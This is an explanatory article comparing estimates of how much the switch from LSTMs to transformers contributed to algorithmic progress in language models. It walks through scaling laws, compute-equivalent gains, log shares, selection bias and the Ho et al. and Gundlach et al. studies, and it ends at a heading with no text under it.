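# How much architecture has contributed to algorithmic progress in language models

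## How the contribution of an architecture is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers need far less computation to train one to a given level of performance than they did a decade ago, and researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress. Part of it comes from changes in architecture, meaning the network's design. The largest architectural change in that time was the move from recurrent networks to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

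How much the transformer contributed is in dispute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, credited it with about 20% of nine years of algorithmic progress in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put its share at about 72% at the training budgets of 2023. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both papers. Both figures are log shares, a way of dividing up gains that multiply. The gap comes mostly from the choice of evidence and the choice of whether to let the transformer's advantage change with the size of the training budget.

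### The two architectures

Both kinds of network work on tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts a text. A recurrent network processes the tokens in order and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates at each step. Anything it uses from earlier in the text has to pass through that summary. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the standard recurrent language model before the transformer. It adds gates, which control what enters and leaves the summary, so that information survives over longer stretches. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a primer, explains that each summary depends on the one before it, so a computer has to calculate them one by one, and training time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

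*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which uses an operation called attention instead of keeping a running summary of the text. For each position in the text, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Any two positions are therefore one step apart, however much text lies between them, and a computer can process every position of a training text at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

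Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text and found that the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use. A test on short passages will therefore tend to show a smaller advantage for transformers than a test on long ones.

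### Loss, compute and scaling laws

Researchers score language models by their loss. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The lowest achievable loss is called the irreducible loss. A better architecture or a larger budget can shrink only the part above it, called the reducible loss.

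Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. Kaplan and colleagues give a simple approximation. When a model processes a token, each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs

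C ≈ 6ND.

This count of operations doesn't capture the transformer's ability to spread training over many chips at once, which shortens a training run without changing the number of operations in it. Ho and colleagues therefore note that their estimate may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use very large amounts of compute.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as models, datasets or budgets grow. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 transformers and fitted

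L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for the network's finite size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, each took between 5 and 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla, which gave the formula its usual name, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99 for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

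If a developer always picks the best split between size and data, both penalty terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the formula collapses into a simpler one:

L = E + A·C^−α.

A and α now stand for different constants. The new α is the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply loss falls with compute. The constants above give α = 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

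### Compute-equivalent gain

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.06, but under the same formula, a model with the best split would reach Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute. For this reason, most work on algorithmic progress translates improvements into compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held performance constant and measured how much the compute needed to reach it had fallen. For a well-known level of accuracy in image recognition, it fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. On one translation task, the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system with 61 times less compute.

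*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines compute-equivalent gain in the form that both sides of the present dispute use. The paper uses it to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training, but the definition also applies to architectures. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, each on a compute budget C. They then estimate C′, the budget at which the old method would have matched the new method's performance. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the new method is worth a fivefold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues add that developers must make the best use of the budget in each case, and that the result holds only relative to a particular family of models, because C′ depends on the old method's own scaling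 curve.

Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a fivefold gain has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the older method. Hernandez and Brown estimated in this way that the largest AI experiments of 2018 had 7.5 million times the effective compute of those of 2012, because they used 300,000 times as many operations and each operation achieved 25 times as much.

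Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that the usual picture of effective compute assumes parallel curves. An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose an old architecture has a reducible loss of 2·C^−0.10, where C is compute in arbitrary units. Design P has a reducible loss of 1.59·C^−0.10, which is lower at every C but has the same exponent. Design S has a reducible loss of 2·C^−0.15, which equals the old architecture's at C = 1 and then falls faster. With logarithmic scales on both axes, all three curves are straight lines, with P parallel to the old architecture's line and S steeper.

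| Compute spent on the new design | Old architecture's compute to match P | Gain from P | Old architecture's compute to match S | Gain from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

P offers a scale-invariant gain, while the gain from S depends on scale. An experimenter who tested both at a budget of 100 would find identical losses and report a gain of 10 for each. One who tested at a budget of 1 would discard S. In general, the gain is proportional to C raised to the power (α_new/α_old − 1), and this power is zero when the exponents are equal. Small errors in an estimated exponent therefore produce large errors in the gain at budgets far from those tested. If the exponent of S were 0.14 instead of 0.15, its gain at a budget of 1,000,000 would be about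 250, a quarter of the figure in the table.

Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of budget, and distinguish it from the single multiplier obtained at a chosen budget. Their function takes the old method's budget as its input, whereas Davidson and colleagues use the new method's. The choice makes no difference for P, but it changes the gain for S. S needs about 21.5 units to match the old architecture at 100 units, a gain of 4.6, whereas the table gives 10 for a budget of 100. A scale-dependent gain also makes it harder to separate invention from spending. If a developer adopts S and then raises the budget from 100 to 10,000, the measured gain over the old architecture rises from 10 to 100 even though the developer has invented nothing new.

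### Log shares

Gains from separate improvements approximately multiply, so a twofold gain and a threefold gain together make a sixfold gain. The total therefore cannot be divided among improvements in simple proportion to their factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and an improvement's log share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at about 7-fold and the total gain from all algorithmic progress at about 20,000-fold. The transformer's share is log(7)/log(20,000), or about 20%. Equivalently, the total gain is a little over 14 doublings, and the transformer accounts for just under 3 of them. Ho and colleagues also found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so the transformer's gain corresponds to nearly two years of progress.

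If the transformer contributed a factor of 7 to a total gain of 20,000, its log share is 20%, and all other improvements together must supply a factor of about 2,900. Gundlach and colleagues later attributed a factor of 352 to the transformer out of a total of 3,360, which leaves less than 10 for everything else. The two estimates differ mainly in the size of the transformer's own gain. The smaller total explains little of the difference in share, since a factor of 7 would have a log share of only 24% even in a total of 3,360.

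### What else can lower the loss

Measuring the contribution of architecture requires separating it from four other things that changed over the same years. One is the rest of the model recipe, meaning the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the parameters' starting values, and the training schedule. Many comparisons change these together with the architecture. For example, *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the effect of switching from the full recipe of GPT-2, a 2019 transformer, to that of the recent open model OLMo-2 with the effect of switching from older to newer training text. The change in recipe includes optimizers and initializations as well as the network, and the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

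More carefully filtered text can also make the same network learn more from the same number of operations, and a count of FLOP doesn't show where the saving came from. Developers can divide compute better between model size and training tokens without changing the architecture or the text. For a tenfold larger budget, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more training tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Raw compute lowers the loss without any algorithmic progress, but when an invention's gain grows with scale, more compute also raises the invention's apparent value.

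Similar estimates of progress may measure different quantities. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published rates that imply halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of the rates are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running one.

### Observation, ablation and scaling experiments

Observational estimates use already published models. Ho and colleagues collected 231 of them and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. This method captures the combined effect of everything researchers changed in practice, including small improvements that nobody has tested separately, but it is much weaker at separating the effects of individual changes. Later models also tend to be larger, so the effects of scale and better algorithms are hard to separate, and Ho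 and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better data from better use of data. The formula also assumes that every laboratory is equally advanced at a given date, which Epoch AI describes as clearly false.

In an ablation, researchers remove or revert one component of a model, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much more compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss. This directly measures the causal effect of that component in that model at that scale. Separate ablations cannot always be combined to explain the total gain. Hernandez and Brown tried to train an efficient image network without batch normalization, but it did not learn at all, so they could not measure that component's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains on the way from their LSTM to a modern transformer and got 21.7, but the gain was only 7.9 when they compared the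 two complete models directly. Log shares assume that gains multiply, so a list of separate ablations can overstate the total.

Scaling experiments train each architecture at many sizes and fit a curve to the results. Only this design measures the slopes directly under controlled conditions, so it is the natural way to tell a case like P from a case like S. It also takes a lot of compute, because each architecture needs its own tuning at each size, and poor tuning can be mistaken for a poor slope. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, used one learning-rate schedule for all their runs, whatever the length of training, and many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the fixed schedule made shorter runs look worse than they were, which contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most of a larger compute budget into model size.

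Experimenters with limited budgets also have to fit their curves on small models and extrapolate to large ones. The formula they fit can predict large models poorly, even when all the models are transformers. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions grew worse as the compute of the training runs increased beyond that of the runs used to fit it.

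## The view that the transformer was one large gain among many

On this view, researchers made language models more efficient year after year, before and after 2017. The transformer was probably the largest single step, but it accounts for less than half of the total gain. The evidence comes mainly from published models.

### Two comparisons in translation

The 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown reported in 2020 is the earliest large estimate for the transformer. It compares the transformer with Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from 2014, on English-to-French translation. Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a full training run and matched Seq2Seq's score about a fifth of the way through.

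Recurrent translation systems improved during the three years between the two systems. Hernandez and Brown also compared the transformer with GNMT, a recurrent system that Google had introduced only a year before and that already used a form of attention, and found a 9-fold gain. The two comparisons use different target scores, so dividing 61 by 9 doesn't exactly measure the progress before the transformer. Still, the difference suggests that a good part of the 61-fold gain came from earlier improvements.

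Both numbers come from a single translation task and measure the compute needed to reach an older system's score. A gain that grows with scale would be smaller at that score than at the transformer's own best score.

### A trend fitted to 231 models

Ho and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language modeling. They gathered about 400 models from roughly 200 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had the publication date, parameter count, training text size and test score that the analysis needed. The scores came from WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which use Wikipedia articles, or Penn Treebank, which uses mostly newspaper text. The sample for the transformer estimate had 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent. In the main analysis, they kept at most three models from each paper, since results from the same paper tend to be similar.

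They then added the calendar to the Chinchilla formula. Instead of the actual number of parameters N and training tokens D, the formula uses effective quantities that grow exponentially with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β.

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are yearly growth rates, so a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

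The fit calculates the growth rate b as g/β, where g is how fast the data term shrinks each year when the amount of text stays the same, and the exponent β is how fast it shrinks as the amount of text grows. In the March 2024 preprint, g is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so b is 0.90. The same calculation for parameters gives a = 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06. Together, a and b imply a halving time of 0.72 years, or just under nine months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of their data and got a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

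This was one of about 90 specifications, which combined 15 versions of the formula with six strengths of a penalty against extreme parameter values. To compare them, the researchers left out one language model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted its score. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each test, but the same exponents and yearly rates for all models. It sets the irreducible loss E to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. The ten best specifications together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

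Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold total. Over nine years, small changes in the halving time change that total greatly. A halving time of 14.3 months would give about 190, and one of 4.5 months about 17 million. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and note that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Such a gain would be hard to observe because early researchers probably did not train language models with very large amounts of compute. They also warn that some innovations may help large models much more than small ones, and the rival account starts from that possibility.

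### How steady the progress was

A trend line would fit a single jump in 2017 reasonably well, so the claim of many gains needs separate support. Ho and colleagues tested separately for a change in the rate of progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was somewhat faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They took this as weak evidence for any general acceleration. They also noted that progress did not clearly slow after 2018, although a slowdown would be expected if the transformer had been the one pivotal invention. However, the test has little statistical power, and the only pronounced change was in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced.

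A more direct check compares models with similar scores. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, published later in 2024, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to match two transformers halved about every 12 months for Megatron-LM and every 17 months for ALiBi. The comparisons cover the years after 2019, when the transformer was already in wide use, so the original switch to transformers cannot explain these gains. The results suggest that later improvements were substantial but slower than the fitted trend. However, each comparison uses only a handful of models, and with the reference models chosen in the preprint, halving times were as short as six months.

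Evidence about progress without the transformer is weaker. When Ho and colleagues excluded transformers from the fit, the central estimate was 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full sample. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative value would mean models were becoming less efficient. With about half the data excluded, they could not establish that the other architectures had improved at all.

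### Scaling and algorithms

Ho and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement in performance came from algorithms. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among factors that work together. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the improvement each one brings. The factors were more parameters, more text, and more efficient use of each.

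Scaling accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, depending on the two models compared. Its share was about 59% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, and 95% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2. Over the whole period, physical compute grew about a million-fold, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold gain from algorithms.

The calculation attributes 79% of the improvement from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer to additional parameters and about 21% to algorithms. Its formula has no term for architecture and makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date, so it assigns the transformer two years of average progress, whatever its real advantage was. The low share for algorithms therefore doesn't rule out a large architectural gain.

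### The transformer term

To estimate that advantage, Ho and colleagues added a multiplier s for transformers:

L = s·(A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β).

For every other architecture, s equals 1. The fitted value for the transformer was about 0.954, so its reducible loss was 4.6% lower (95% interval 3.0 to 7.0%) than that of another network with the same number of parameters, amount of training text and publication date.

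A 4.6% reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute, because loss falls very slowly with compute in this fit. If developers split their compute budgets optimally, the exponents of 0.068 and 0.040 combine to about 0.025, so ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 6%. Ho and colleagues calculated that an older architecture would need 7.2 times the compute to make up the difference, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

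The estimate assumes a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the frontier at the time. At 10²² FLOP the gain was 6.6. The gain barely changes over this thousandfold range because the multiplier reduces the loss by the same percentage at every size.

The numbers are somewhat different in the NeurIPS version, for which Ho and colleagues rechecked their data, corrected errors, and changed how they combined the specifications. The reduction in loss became 5.4% and the gain 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. They put the log share at 23%.

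In a 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues write that the same study found a much larger gain, 60-fold, from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Neither version of the study contains this estimate, but both quote Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold gain in translation, which is probably where the number came from. A 60-fold gain would double the transformer's share.

| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Gain | Log share of a 20,000-fold total | Share at the ends of the interval |
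|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 preprint | 7.2 | 20% | 12% to 39% |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | 9.6 | 23% | 15% to 36% |
| Figure quoted by Gundlach and colleagues | 60 | 41% | none given |

Even the upper ends of the two intervals leave the transformer with less than half of the total. But the intervals do not cover uncertainty about the form of the formula, and three of the alternative specifications in the NeurIPS version gave the transformer a notably larger gain. The total is also uncertain. The preferred specification in that version has a halving time of 6.1 months, which would compound to a total gain of about 210,000-fold over nine years and reduce the transformer's share to 18%. The published 23% uses a total of 20,000-fold, which is close to what the median halving time across specifications, 7.5 months, implies.

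Most of the other gains are a remainder whose causes the method doesn't identify. The only other innovation the study measured separately was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. In its summary of the preprint, Epoch AI, where most of the researchers worked, estimated the rule's contribution at 8 to 16 months of progress, equivalent to a two- to fourfold gain. The NeurIPS version reduced this to a 1.25- to 1.6-fold gain for models up to the size of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022.

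### One exponent for every architecture

The multiplier s moves the transformer's curve down without changing its slope on a logarithmic plot. If the transformer's loss fell faster with compute, the extra improvement would have to appear in the formula as an effect of something else, such as the passage of time or the amount of text.

Ho and colleagues knew that recurrent networks and transformers might scale differently, so they tested versions of the formula with other exponents. One gave transformers their own exponents, and two others let the exponents of all models drift with the calendar year. They report that these alternatives predicted held-out scores nearly as well as the preferred version, accounting for 88 to 91% of the variation. They concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed little, partly because the drift they estimated was very small. A version in which drift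 was the only form of progress did about as badly as one with no progress. But a slow drift common to all architectures is a poor approximation of a difference between two architectures.

The version with separate exponents for transformers is a better test. According to the main text, the preferred version outperformed it, but the error table in the NeurIPS appendix shows the opposite at every penalty strength. The appendix also includes versions without any progress over time, so the two effects can be compared. The numbers below are the lowest average squared errors on held-out models.

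| | No progress over time | Steady yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| Same exponents for all architectures | 0.0629 | 0.0468 |
| Separate exponents for transformers | 0.0567 | 0.0438 |

Giving transformers their own exponents lowers the error in both columns, which is slight evidence for a difference in slope. Adding yearly progress lowers the error more, in both rows. This is some of the best evidence in the study for gains beyond the transformer, because the date improves the predictions even when transformers have their own scaling law. But the differences between the versions with yearly progress are small, and Ho and colleagues do not report whether they are statistically significant.

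The gains in prediction attributed to a model's date don't necessarily come from better algorithms, because they include any improvement in the training text. The estimates suggest that nearly all the progress was in the use of data, but the split between data and parameters is unstable. In the resampled fits, the rate of progress for one tends to fall when the rate for the other rises, and neither rate is statistically significant on its own.

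Changes in testing may also account for some of the transformer's estimated gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, by about 10%. Switching from whole words to word fragments lowered one recurrent model's perplexity by about 30%. Developers adopted word fragments at around the time of the first GPT models, so a comparison of architectures could credit the transformer with some of that improvement. However, adding vocabulary size to the formula did not change the halving time much. The researchers also calculated that longer contexts, which give the model more preceding text to use, may have lowered the loss by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They did not control for context length when they estimated the transformer's gain.

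### Selection bias

Another objection is to the assumption that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after learning how good their algorithms are. A statistical fit can then fail to separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithms.

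To make the argument precise, Whitfill ignores the parameter term and the irreducible loss. Taking logarithms of what remains gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − g(Y − Y₀) − βε.

The new term, ε, is the part of a laboratory's algorithmic quality that the publication year does not predict. Ho and colleagues have no measure of ε, so their fit omits it. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more text, the fit credits the text with some of the improvement that the algorithms produced. The estimate of β is then too high, and the rate of progress, g/β, is too low. If laboratories with better algorithms use less text, the errors go the other way. In a large sample, the bias in g/β is

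−(g/β + Cov(ln D, Y)/Var(Y)) × Cov(ln D, ε)/(V + Cov(ln D, ε)).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and Var is the variance. V is the variance in ln D that remains after accounting for the year. The amount of text has grown over time, so the first bracket is positive. If V + Cov(ln D, ε) is also positive, the bias has the opposite sign to the covariance between text and hidden quality.

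Whitfill doesn't claim to know the sign of the covariance. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make it positive. But a company with better algorithms may release the leading model without collecting as much text as its rivals, which would make the covariance negative.

The evidence for a negative covariance is a mismatch between two estimates of the exponent β. Controlled experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give a value of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Because the rate of progress is g/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would cut the estimated rate to about a ninth. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

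A ninefold error in the growth rate is much more serious than a ninefold error in the total gain. Dividing a total gain of 22,000-fold by nine still leaves about 2,400-fold, but dividing the growth rate by nine lengthens the halving time from eight months to six years, which reduces the total gain over nine years to about threefold.

Whitfill also ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the study. The simulation set the true rate of progress at 45% a year and varied the correlation between text and hidden quality from −1 to 1. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. A fairly strong negative correlation therefore roughly doubled the apparent rate, far short of a ninefold error. The result depends on how much laboratories differ in hidden quality, and Whitfill cautions against taking the exact sizes seriously.

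Ho and colleagues had already noticed that their exponents were much lower than those of the Chinchilla formula, and they offered another explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over most of that range, Ho and colleagues' curve, the Chinchilla curve and the earlier curve from Kaplan and colleagues have similar slopes despite their different exponents, so it is hard to tell them apart using these data.

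The treatment of irreducible loss probably explains much of this. With E set to zero, an exponent describes how quickly the whole loss falls, while the Chinchilla exponents describe only the part above 1.69. For a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP divided well between parameters and data, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.60, of which 0.91 is reducible. Ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible part, or about 10% of the whole, compared with about 6% in the preprint's fit. By this rough comparison, the two fits differ by a factor of about two at that budget. Even halving the growth rate, though, would reduce the 22,000-fold total to about 150.

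Ho and colleagues give little weight to the irreducible loss as an explanation, because they got similar exponents when they included it. But they estimated it to be about zero on WikiText-103, so their fit did not test the effect of a value like 1.69.

An error in the exponent would affect the transformer's share less than it would affect the overall rate. In the simplified formula, the logarithm of the transformer's gain is −ln(s)/β, and the logarithm of the total gain over T years is gT/β. Dividing the first by the second gives −ln(s)/(gT). β cancels, so correcting the exponent would shrink both gains without changing the share. The share still depends on g and s, which selection can also distort, and on the assumption that all architectures have the same exponent.

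Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, later called the selection argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI newsletter. He now gives the 2024 estimate as a threefold improvement per year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. The interval is wider than in the original paper because it uses updated data. At 1.5-fold per year, the total over nine years would be about 38-fold.

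Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen severalfold each year, because estimates by different methods support this. One of his examples is gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with similar training compute. He calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold improvement per year. But he doubts that a long series of new algorithms produced these gains. He suspects that much of the measured progress came from better training data and from a few innovations, including the transformer, whose advantage increased as developers spent more on compute.

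## The view that the transformer supplied most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress up to 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and argue that this switch became more valuable as developers spent more on training. Their evidence comes mainly from models they trained themselves. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, accounted for a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023. A 2026 revision, with larger LSTMs in the experiment, lowered the total to 3,360-fold. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the higher number. In both versions of the paper, the transformer accounts for more than 70% of the 2023 total on a log scale.

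### The missing gains

Gundlach and colleagues set out to rebuild the 22,000-fold total of Ho and colleagues from its parts. They reverted components of a small modern transformer to older versions and compared the transformer with an LSTM. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Some improvements are hard to test in small models, so they took estimates for those from other studies. These were up to 2-fold for mixture of experts (a transformer variant in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters), up to 3-fold for better training text, and 1.68-fold for better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Multiplying all these gains gives a total of about 80-fold.

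The 22,000-fold total is about 275 times larger. The gap may be even wider, because Gundlach and colleagues date that total to 2012–2023, while Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014–2023. Adding two years at a halving time of eight months would multiply the total by eight.

Part of the gap could come from an error in the observational total, as Whitfill's argument about selection bias suggests, and part could come from many small innovations that nobody has tested. Gundlach and colleagues investigated another possibility, that some innovations save far more compute in large models than in the small ones researchers use for ablations.

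### The scaling experiment

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model at many sizes. The first is an LSTM that follows good practice from 2017. It has a single layer, which did better than two layers at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. The second is a modern transformer that uses today's standard components. The third, which they call the Retro Transformer, stands in for a transformer of about 2017. It is the modern transformer with four choices changed back to an earlier style: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of token positions, and the learning-rate schedule.

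They trained all the models on C4, a large collection of web text, in passages of 128 tokens. Such short passages probably favored the LSTM, which falls behind mainly on later tokens. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. Chinchilla is about 2,400 times the size of the largest of them. Each model had 40 training tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, to ensure that every run reached its best loss for the compute spent. The largest runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND approximation.

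The researchers gave each architecture the same tuning effort. They searched for the best learning rate at four or more model sizes, fitted a trend through the results, and used it to set the rate at every size. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. This helped the LSTM considerably on web text, lowering the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test on one small LSTM.

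For each architecture, the researchers took the best losses at each compute budget from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law, A·C^−α. Fitting the irreducible loss separately for each architecture gave values close to 1.9, and other researchers' estimates on similar text range from 1.68 to 2.01. The coefficients in the table are approximate and reproduce the published gains.

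| Model | Exponent α | Coefficient A | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 41 | 14.3% |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | about 77 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 89 | 19.3% |

The LSTM's low coefficient, A, is not an advantage, because A is the reducible loss that the fitted line predicts for a budget of 1 FLOP, where no model exists. Within the experiment's range of budgets, the LSTM has the highest loss and the flattest line. On the fitted lines, the modern transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5.

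The lines for the two transformers are nearly parallel. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the changes since 2017 gave a roughly constant gain, while the gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer grows with scale. They also trained the modern transformer with an older optimizer and found little difference in slope. The later refinements resemble design P in the invented example, and the transformer resembles design S.

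Outside work gives some support to the transformers' exponents. The 2025 version's value of 0.094 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues measured in 2024 with the same tokenizer. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work to compare with the LSTM's exponent, on which the size of the gain depends just as much.

### Which budget to hold fixed

To apply these fits to real models, Gundlach and colleagues needed a typical amount of training compute for each year. They used a trend for notable AI models, whose training compute grew 4.1-fold per year and reached about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. That is about 65,000 times the compute of the largest run in the experiment, though the largest models of 2023 used much more.

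At this budget, the gain depends heavily on whether one fixes the LSTM's compute or the transformer's. In both cases, setting the two fitted lines equal gives the budget the other model would need.

| Model with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Its reducible loss | Budget the other model needs to match it | Gain of the modern transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.35 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 365 |
| Modern transformer | 0.78 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,600 |

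The same two lines therefore give a gain of 365 or one ten times larger, depending on which model has the fixed budget. The gain is larger when the transformer has it, because the models are then compared at a much lower loss, where the lines are further apart. For these two models, the logarithm of the larger gain is always 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, times that of the smaller.

The paper's formal definition holds the old method's budget fixed, which implies a gain of 365. The reported totals appear to hold the new method's budget fixed instead. For the 2017-style transformer, the fits give a gain of about 230 with the LSTM's budget fixed and about 1,400 with the transformer's. The paper reports a gain of about 1,300 for that transformer at 2023 budgets, if developers divide compute well between parameters and training text. Similarly, the reported gain for 2017 is 77, and the fits give between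 80 and 90 with the transformer's budget fixed at that year's typical level and about 30 with the LSTM's fixed there.

Which number is right depends on the question. The larger gain estimates how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match a 2023 transformer. But it relies on a prediction for an LSTM trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the experiment. The smaller gain requires less extrapolation, and estimates how much compute the transformer saves on a task that a large LSTM could already do.

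The convention matters most when Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total. Ho and colleagues' yearly multiplier is the same at every budget, so only Gundlach and colleagues' total depends on which budget is held fixed. They can account for a 3,360-fold gain with the transformer's budget fixed, but their fits account for only about a 600-fold gain with the LSTM's budget fixed.

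### The division of the 2023 total

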